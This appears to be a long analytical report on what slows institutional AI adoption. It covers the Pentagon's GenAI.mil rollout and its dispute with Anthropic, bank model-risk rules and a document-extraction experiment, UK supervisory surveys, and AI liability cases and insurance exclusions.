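These figures can't all be right. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quoted James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the larger number, also from a senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number of users, so at least one of the officials was using an old or different count. The June figure, from *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), is almost certainly a total mislabelled as a daily count, because it falls between the totals for May and September, and Mazol put the number of people who use generative AI "pretty much every day" at about half a million.

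Half a million daily users is 17 percent of the workforce, which would be a good result for a tool less than a year old, but the number of prompts seems low for that much use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, or 44 each in five and a half months, which is fewer than two a week. Even if half a million people had written all of those prompts and had used the tool since December, they would have averaged only about one each per working day. Either use rose a lot over the summer or "every day" is an exaggeration.

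The General Services Administration (GSA) built a chatbot for its own staff. Its evaluation classed 24 percent of employees as having tried the tool at least once and 9 percent as weekly users. Among employees who answered its survey, the shares were 38 and 22 percent. People who use a tool are more likely to answer questions about it, so a survey alone would have more than doubled the estimate of weekly use. This is a good reason to distrust company surveys in which managers estimate use. Of the few dozen respondents who had never used the chatbot, those who avoided AI altogether most often said that it wasn't useful for their work, and the rest most often said that they used a different AI tool.

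GenAI.mil shows that a large and cautious institution can give more than a million people access to AI within two months if its leaders want to and the product has already passed security review. DefenseScoop found a mixed reception and many questions among staff in the first week. The platform is a poor test of whether approvals delay harder projects, because a general chatbot needs no connection to payroll or medical records. Even in the MIT report, most organisations that piloted one went on to implement it. In April 2026 an official said that staff had used the platform to create 100,000 agents, but nobody has published how many are still in use or an estimate of what the platform has done for the department's work.

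The department's next constraint may be computing power rather than approvals. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity".

### Removing a system already in use

The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed that approval to operate is not permanent. Claude was already running in the department's systems, and officials had planned to add it to GenAI.mil. Anthropic's contracts ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept that term on 26 February.

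Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most. The President had also directed the whole government to stop using them.

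Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and voided it on 27 August, along with the government-wide directive and a ban on contractors. According to MINT Research's summary of her reasoning, Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, and that the government's whole technical case rested on one four-page memorandum. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new model before approving it. Hegseth had also failed to explain, as the law requires, why less drastic measures would not be enough.

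On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority held that the law concerns a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant saboteurs, not a company openly enforcing its contract. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to one. Until then both rulings stand, so the August decision voided only one of the two labels.

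The department lost Claude even though nobody had found a fault in a trial or a security review. The department and the supplier disagreed about what a buyer may do with the product, and the department ended the dispute by using a purchasing power that Congress had designed for other threats. A conversion rate would count Claude as a success because it reached production. A buyer could fairly argue that a supplier's restrictions are a real operational risk and should be settled before deployment, which supports a stricter purchasing review at the start.

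CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that any technology supplier with limits in its contract could now face the same treatment. CCIA is a trade association for such suppliers, so it has an interest in raising the concern, but Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. If suppliers believe the warning, some will drop their restrictions and others will avoid defence work, which would leave the department with fewer alternative products. Replacing a system can also take longer than removing one. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, but it took almost nine months after the launch of GenAI.mil to add the platform's second and third models.

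## Document work in regulated finance

Long before chatbots existed, banks had a formal process for deciding whether to trust the statistical models that price loans and estimate losses. Supervisors and risk staff are now working out how much of that process should apply to newer AI tools. Much of the work that banks and investment funds want to give these tools is reading documents. A tool might copy the fees out of a fund's prospectus, check new clients against a list of restricted names, or work out whether two statements agree. AI can do this work impressively in demonstrations, which test very little of what a bank needs to know.

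Suppose a tool fills in twelve fields from each fund document and gets each field right 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will complete 54 percent of documents without a mistake, so a committee that watches it read one document will probably see no errors. If the vendor tries three documents and shows the committee the best result, the chance of seeing no errors rises to about 90 percent. Over 1,000 documents, the tool gets about 600 of 12,000 fields wrong. Bank staff have to find those errors, and the bank is responsible to its clients and its supervisor for any they miss, possibly without insurance that covers the loss.

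### Inventory, validation and monitoring

Model risk management is the practice of controlling the harm that a wrong or misused model can do. A bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to judge the risk of each. The bank validates each model before first using it. People with the expertise and independence to criticise the model examine its design, test its results and write down its limitations. The bank then monitors the model in use, because customers, markets and data change.

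In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which became the main American statement of these practices. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance is looser. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 applied to banks of every size, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot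 that summarises the applicants' files. The footnote leaves banks to choose controls for excluded tools using their own risk practices.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, had argued six months earlier that clarifying the old guidance would reduce barriers to AI adoption. The new guidance clarified the rules for older kinds of AI, but not for the kind that most document tools now use. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out the rest themselves. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones, and this request may eventually lead to a standard.

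Having no standard could delay a project as much as a strict standard would. Without a standard to show when the work is finished, each bank's validators decide how much testing is enough, and a cautious validator can always ask for more.

Traditional validation also fits these tools badly. Validators of a loan model study how it turns inputs into outputs, but a language model is too complex for that, and its supplier may not share the code or training data. Validators can also compare a loan model's predicted defaults with actual defaults, but no later outcome will show whether a contract summary was accurate, so someone has to read the contract.

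Supervisors are examining banks' use of generative AI even though the guidance leaves it out. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine inspections. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the state supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for their examiners. The OCC (2026) has also given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. The framework covers testing, human approval, suppliers and an extension of model risk management. SR 26-2 does not require banks to validate a chatbot, but a risk officer would be unwise to go into an examination without having done so.

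### Seventy-two combinations

In July 2026 the independent researcher Prerit Ahuja published *The Checking Problem*, an experiment on the gap between a good demonstration and a usable tool. Ahuja chose six document tasks of a kind that regulated firms do every day.

| Task | Documents | Average accuracy | Same answer on repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy twelve fields from a fund document | Synthetic | 100% | 99% |
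| Screen names against a list of 36 | Synthetic | 98% | 100% |
| Check whether a closing balance adds up, and find any discrepancy | Synthetic | 80% | 91% |
| Classify a client under EU investment rules | Synthetic | 89% | 97% |
| Summarise a fund filing and cite the source of each claim | Real | 96% | Not assessed |
| Compare fees and withdrawal terms across four filings | Real | 88% | 53% |

Four AI models, two closed commercial ones and two with downloadable weights, did each task in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document gave no support. The third added another pass in which the model checked its work against the source and corrected it. With six tasks, this made 72 combinations, and Ahuja ran each one three times.

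To pass the demonstration test, a combination had to get everything right in one run on one case. The production test had four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** at least 99 percent of answers were correct across all cases and runs.
- **Repeatability:** the same input gave the same output every time.
- **Traceable sources:** at least 95 percent of the cited passages appeared in the document.
- **Informative confidence:** the tool was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5, and Ahuja required 0.70.

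Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration, and 32 of those (56 percent) also passed the production test. The other 25 failed as follows.

| Criterion | Combinations that failed it | Failed only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22 | 2 |
| Informative confidence | 15 | 0 |
| Repeatability | 8 | 3 |
| Traceable sources | 6 | 0 |

Ahuja concludes that accuracy alone does not predict whether a tool is ready for production. This is true, but 22 of the 25 tools that failed had accuracy problems, and the other three failed only on repeatability. The criteria for sources and confidence therefore ruled out no additional tools. A bank that had tested each tool on more documents, and run each document three times, would have rejected the same 25.

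If real tools behave like these, most refusals on these grounds would be justified. Each of the 25 made too many mistakes or gave different answers to the same question, and a longer pilot would have found these faults before the project reached a validator.

The balance-checking task shows how a demonstration can mislead. One of the downloadable models got 32 percent of its answers right, while the other three averaged 96 percent. The weak model did about as well as chance when asked whether a statement balanced, and much worse when asked for the amount of the discrepancy. It would therefore have had about an even chance of passing a demonstration that asked only whether one statement balanced. Choosing the most advanced model would not reliably have solved the problem, since the mid-tier commercial model was slightly more accurate than the frontier one on this task and overall.

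### The review burden

Ahuja's more useful idea is the review burden, the share of a tool's output that a person must check to keep the remaining errors below a set limit. The limit here is 1 percent of all answers. The reviewer starts with the tool's lowest-confidence answers and stops at a chosen confidence level. Ahuja set that level using half of the cases and then applied it to the other half, as a firm would when moving from a pilot to new work.

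| | Plain | Cites sources and states confidence | Also checks its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Share a person must check | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Combinations that stayed within the error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Response time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

Asking for citations and confidence did not make the tools more accurate, but it let a reviewer skip half of the output and added about two seconds of computing. The self-checking set-up took more than twice as long as the plain one and reduced the review burden only slightly more. Ahuja writes that only this set-up broke the error limit, but by the counts above it did so in four combinations and the second set-up did so in three. The 44 percent is also lower than the 47 percent that Ahuja calculated as the minimum for a reviewer who knew in advance where the errors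 were. The most likely reason is that reviewers following the rule would have stopped too early and let errors through.

The 100 percent for plain tools is true by definition, because a reviewer can't rank answers that come without a stated confidence and so, under Ahuja's rule, must check them all. But a bank could check a random sample instead. Every model copied the twelve fields perfectly in every set-up. If a reviewer checks about 300 fields, or 25 documents, and finds no mistakes, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. That holds only while new documents resemble the sample, so the bank would have to keep sampling.

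The 49 percent is an average over very different tasks. A reviewer could safely skip most of the copied fields but would have to read nearly all the summaries, where the confidence measure averaged 0.52, barely better than chance. Across all tasks, the measure averaged about 0.63 in the second set-up and 0.65 in the third, both below Ahuja's own standard of 0.70.

The time a tool saves depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand. If checking the AI's version takes two minutes, the bank saves eight minutes even when a person checks everything. If checking takes nine minutes, full review saves one minute per task, while checking only 49 percent of tasks would save more than five on average. So a reliable confidence signal is most useful where checking is slow. Checking is slowest in work that calls for judgement, such as summarising and comparing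 documents, but the confidence signal was close to useless on the summaries. Software teams have a similar problem reviewing AI-written code.

### Weak points in the experiment

Ahuja set the production standard alone, from professional experience, and published it in full so that others could dispute it. The standard needs that scrutiny because the 56 percent figure depends on where the thresholds are set. Ahuja did not test human staff on the same documents. They might also fall short of 99 percent accuracy and would probably not give identical answers three times. The accuracy score also counts all errors equally. In name screening, Ahuja describes a missed match as a regulatory incident and a false match as an operational cost, and a bank would care far more about the missed match.

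All 32 combinations that passed used synthetic documents. Ahuja wrote a program that chose the values first and built the documents around them, so the right answers were certain. Because these documents are cleaner than real ones, Ahuja expects the gap between demonstration and production to be wider in practice. None of the 24 combinations tested on real filings passed. That fits the expectation, but the two tasks that used real filings also needed the most writing and comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of messy documents from that of harder tasks.

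Ahuja requires a tool to meet all four criteria, but the plain tools do not report confidence and so cannot meet the fourth. They seem to have been exempted from it, because otherwise the plain tools that copied fields perfectly would appear in the table as failing on confidence alone, and no entry does. Some of the 32 "production-ready" combinations are therefore probably plain tools, and by Ahuja's measure a person would have to check all of their output.

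The plain set-up's 100 percent accuracy on the summaries is also hard to reconcile with the finding that no summarising combination passed the production test. Ahuja did not assess repeatability for summaries, so these combinations could only have failed on sources or confidence, and the table shows no such failures.

The sample is also small. Even if the 57 combinations were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 56 percent figure would run from about 43 to 68 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the same four models did the same six tasks. Nor is the figure a conversion rate for pilots, because no firm was involved and the test left out three things that Ahuja thinks a regulated firm needs: a recorded human sign-off, stable behaviour when the supplier updates the model, and proof that data stays where it should.

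During the study, the answer key for the classification task wrongly recorded an invented client as meeting every size threshold, when it fell just below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's automated checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible. A bank's validators also need an answer key, and they have no independent way to check it on questions that depend on legal judgement.

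### What British supervisors found

Since 2023, British firms have worked under a separate set of principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The PRA applies them to AI as well as to older models. The Bank also surveys firms about AI every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers. The Bank published the latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86 percent of them use AI, up from 75 percent of a smaller, different group in 2024. The 105 firms that completed the full survey described what their AI agents may do.

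| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row is about two firms. No more than 9 percent expect to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades either, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

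So finance has adopted agents widely while keeping a person to review the AI's work before a decision is made. The survey does not measure the burden of that review. It counts a firm as having deployed agents whether its staff accept most suggestions at a glance or redo the work from scratch.

The survey also shows that firms run many systems without the controls that model risk management calls for. Although 94 percent have firm-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the systems that firms consider highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier. But 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms claim a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems and 81 percent rely mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Firms have used AI despite weak controls, as US agencies have with their high-impact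 systems.

Supervisors have found similar gaps in banks' own records. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for risk officers, describes a bank whose policy rates every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventory lists some as low. The slides also warn that firms test models on clean data and then use them on messy data, which makes the test results look too good, and that checking a self-adjusting model every six months may not be often enough. Heads of model risk at ten banks and building societies told the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) that their early AI experiments had exposed gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation.

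The most detailed figures on what holds AI back are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), for which 118 firms rated each constraint.

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of skills | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |
| Safety, security and robustness of the models | 19% | 32% | 30% |
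| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| The FCA's Consumer Duty, on fair treatment of customers | 5% | 21% | 23% |

The Bank ranks safety first among non-regulatory constraints, but by its own percentages a shortage of skills holds back more firms to a large or medium extent. Among regulatory constraints, only data protection comes close. The 2026 survey asked specifically about tools from outside suppliers. Information security and resilience constrained 40 percent of firms, and 34 percent could not see well enough into the supplier's system. A validator would run into both problems, and a bank cannot solve either without the supplier's help.

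The Bank of England (2026) also held three roundtables in late 2025, where firms explained how approvals slow them down. Risk departments are cautious, partly because they lack AI expertise and want to be able to prove compliance. Contracts take a long time because many AI suppliers do not know what regulated firms must demand of them. Some projects are delayed further because the law requires a data protection assessment. No one estimated how many weeks these delays add, and participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive.

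Firms at the roundtables supported the PRA's rules and mostly did not want new ones for AI. They were speaking to their own supervisor, with the FCA and the Treasury present, so their support should carry somewhat less weight. Their criticism of their own methods is more convincing. Several participants thought validators should spend less effort explaining how a model works inside, and more on testing what the whole system does and limiting the damage it can cause.

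Ahuja's tests are an early version of that approach, and a firm could run most of them during a pilot. Running the same document three times and looking up the cited passages takes very little effort. A project team that did so from the first week would have evidence ready when its validators asked for it.

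## Liability and insurance

An AI tool can pass all of a bank's validation tests and still make mistakes that harm customers. Before putting a pilot into production, a company will want to know how much it could owe for such mistakes and who would share the cost. If nobody can say, the pilot may go no further, even if the trial succeeded. In January 2026, US insurers gained standard policy wording that lets them refuse claims connected with generative AI, which makes these questions harder for some buyers to answer. There is good evidence that insurers want this wording, but very little that it has stopped anyone from using AI.

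### From a possible claim to a refusal

Suppose a customer-service chatbot would save a firm $200,000 a year after the vendor's fee. The firm's lawyers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a wrong answer leads to a $20 million claim. The expected loss, the chance times the size of the claim, is $20,000 a year, so the chatbot is worth having. But if the lawyers can only say that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2,000 to $200,000 a year, and the top of that range equals the whole saving. A cautious lawyer will plan for the top of the range and advise against the project, even though nobody has found a fault in the chatbot.

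An unlikely $20 million claim could also bankrupt a small firm. Firms buy insurance mainly for losses like this. Without insurance, a large bank might still go ahead with a project and absorb the rare loss, while a small firm could reasonably turn the same project down.

The vendor will usually pay very little. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other model providers offer similar terms. In the example, the vendor would owe at most $60,000 of a $20 million claim. The large providers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for injury, defamation or discrimination.

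Lawyers usually advise on a project and leave the decision to an executive, but an executive who ignores written advice will take the blame if something goes wrong. The lawyers also have reason to be cautious, since they may be blamed for a claim and will get no credit for the savings. This reasoning is plausible, but no published figures show how many pilots legal departments have stopped over liability. Madrona's survey of stalled pilots combined security, privacy and compliance into one answer, so its results cannot isolate liability.

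Customers' insurance requirements may limit the use of AI more than the risk of lawsuits does. CSIS points out that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. A building contractor whose policy excludes AI could lose work this way without ever facing a claim.

### What the standard wording removes

Most US insurers base their commercial general liability policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies cover a business when it injures someone, damages their property or causes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. Older forms did not mention AI, so they covered AI-related losses by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

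Since January, insurers have been able to attach any of three optional amendments.

| Form | Cover it removes for harm "arising out of" generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and finished work |

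The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", the trade association for independent insurance agents, gives the full definition, which lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Chatbots and coding assistants clearly qualify. A program that scores loan applications may not, though an insurer could argue that a score is a "response". Lyons's example of the danger to insurers is a vision system that approves thousands of defective products on a production line, but a system that only sorts good parts from bad might also fall outside the definition.

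Courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose causal link. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes a researcher at Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, on a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to that claim.

Insurers want these exclusions because they reasonably worry that one AI defect could produce thousands of claims at once. They can normally pool risks because one customer's fire does not cause another's, but thousands of companies now use the same few AI models. Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms, also defends them as a way to keep the rest of a customer's cover available. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes him as saying that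 underwriters without exclusions might "just walk away from the risk".

These three forms should matter little to many office pilots, because general liability policies do not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss or a claim of discrimination in hiring. A fund manager whose tool misreads a fee would turn to its professional liability policy, and an employer whose software rejects older applicants would turn to its employment practices policy. Either firm could accept the broadest ISO exclusion without losing protection for that tool.

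### Broader exclusions in other policies

Exclusions in those other policies could therefore do more to discourage office use of AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley asked regulators to approve wording that removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkley has introduced absolute exclusions in policies for directors and officers, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Because the wording includes "alleged" use, an insurer might have a reason to refuse a company's claim if the person suing the company merely mentions AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

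Some exclusions cover more than a company's use of AI. A clause in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, including its assessment of the threat from competitors. If shareholders sued directors for underestimating that threat, the directors could be uninsured, even if the company used no AI. Hamilton, another insurer, limits its exclusion to generative AI but applies it to claims "in any way involving" the technology, according to Policyholder Pulse.

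CSIS reproduces a chart by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that shows how eight types of corporate policy treat 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are "excluded", and CSIS calls the chart a map of what insurance does not cover. But many exclusions are to be expected, because companies buy different policies for different risks. If exactly one type of policy covered each risk in full, 98 of the combinations would still be "excluded". It is more worrying that some of the risks have no cover under any type of policy. Discrimination by hiring tools, privacy breaches and physical injury could all be covered under at least one type when the association published the chart in October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect.

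### How many policies have changed

The best count, from Trades Coverage, is 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These figures count filing records, not policies or insurers. A company that files one form in every state creates about 50 records, and many companies filed more than one form. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions.

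A record "in force" means the insurer may use the form in that state. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the 2,369 records, but they cannot show how many policies contain the exclusion. The number could be far higher than 2,369, since a large insurer has many thousands of customers, or much lower, since insurers may not use the forms they file. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it. In July Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the forms.

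Regulators have rarely objected. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April that states had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites a much lower approval rate, just over 41 percent, from the data company Insuraviews. But Insuraviews found that regulators had refused under 1 percent, so most of the rest were probably undecided. Regulators who refused objected to overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, clauses that freed the insurer from defending its customer, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

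About 40 percent of the AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the main policy's limit. If insurers attach these exclusions, a firm could lose its cover for a $20 million claim, the kind it most needs to insure against, while keeping it for an ordinary AI mistake.

A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover and so could benefit from the exclusions, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not address AI. Competition may discourage insurers from using the exclusions, because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive when nearly every customer uses AI. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini,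 2026) reported that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, had warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents. Most agents already in use are silent risks, meaning that insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude them. An industry report from July estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced.

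### Policies written for AI

A small market now sells the cover that the exclusions remove.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed accuracy | Insurer and customer must agree on a measure |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million, with certification and quarterly outside tests |
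| Testudo | Claims from third parties harmed by AI output | Not for firms that develop or customise models |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act | Not for users of outside services such as ChatGPT |

CSIS considers these limits small because the largest AI lawsuits run into billions of dollars, but those lawsuits are mainly against AI developers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over copyright and is a poor guide to the risk for a firm that puts a chatbot on its website. A $25 million policy would cover the whole claim in the example above. The restrictions may be a bigger problem than the limits, because a firm that adapts someone else's model for its own use could have trouble finding an insurer.

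PYMNTS reports annual premiums ranging from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. Almost any useful tool would still be worth having at the lowest premiums, but the highest would exceed the savings from many pilots. AIUC's tests add another approval step, although a company could show the results to its own security and legal reviewers.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think fears that AI will be uninsurable will prove exaggerated. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Both could be right, in which case the next few years will be harder for small firms than for large ones.

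### A chatbot's advice and a hiring tool's rejections

A company needs liability insurance for its AI only if it can be held responsible for what the AI does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay CAD 812, including interest and fees.

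The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. A company is responsible for the information on its website, whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it. A lawyer reviewing a chatbot can tell from the case who would have to pay the customer, but can learn little about how much a worse mistake would cost.

The issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the software company can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and every employer turned him down. He sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday says it is a software vendor and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

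The case is before Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's California lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin (2024) ruled in July that Mobley could sue Workday as an agent of the employers. US discrimination law covers employers' agents, and employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. HR Dive reported a further ruling that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees.

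In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers were also liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this liability could extend to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin rejected a new argument that Workday was liable as a direct employer.

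So far the court has decided only which claims can proceed, and nobody has proved that the software discriminated. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse to allow wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the people who joined the group, and that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

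Workday, the defendant in Mobley, sells AI hiring tools that its customers deploy, although CSIS describes the case as a test of what happens when a company that deploys AI becomes the defendant. If Mobley wins, buyers of hiring software will be able to share the cost of a claim with the vendor, and vendors will have a stronger reason to test for bias. They may also charge more or withdraw some features. Sellers (2026) warns in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that buyers would remain liable.

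### European law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. If the product's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it when it is likely. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so a clause capping liability at 12 months' fees would not protect it.

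The directive covers individuals who suffer death, injury, or damage to property or data, but not damage to things they use only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have relied on it. The directive therefore matters far more to a company that sells medical software than to one whose chatbot answers questions about fares. A firm that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can count as its manufacturer, which may make some firms wary of customising AI.

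A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people who claim that someone was at fault for harm from AI to obtain evidence and prove that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025. Those claims still depend on each country's law, so a company that uses the same system in several EU countries may face different rules in each.

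The AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm and imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses. In July 2026 the EU delayed those duties, six days before the first were due to start.

| AI Act rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as tools that screen job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
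| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A company that puts a hiring tool into production in December 2026 has about a year before the high-risk duties begin. If it expects to use the tool for several years, its lawyers still have to plan for those duties, so the delay may help short projects more than long ones.

### Whether the law changes adoption

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised survey experiment by Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, with more than a thousand US managers. Managers who read about AI regulation before answering questions about their plans intended to adopt less AI than those who did not. One version of the text reminded managers that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already apply to AI, which comes close to testing the effect of liability.

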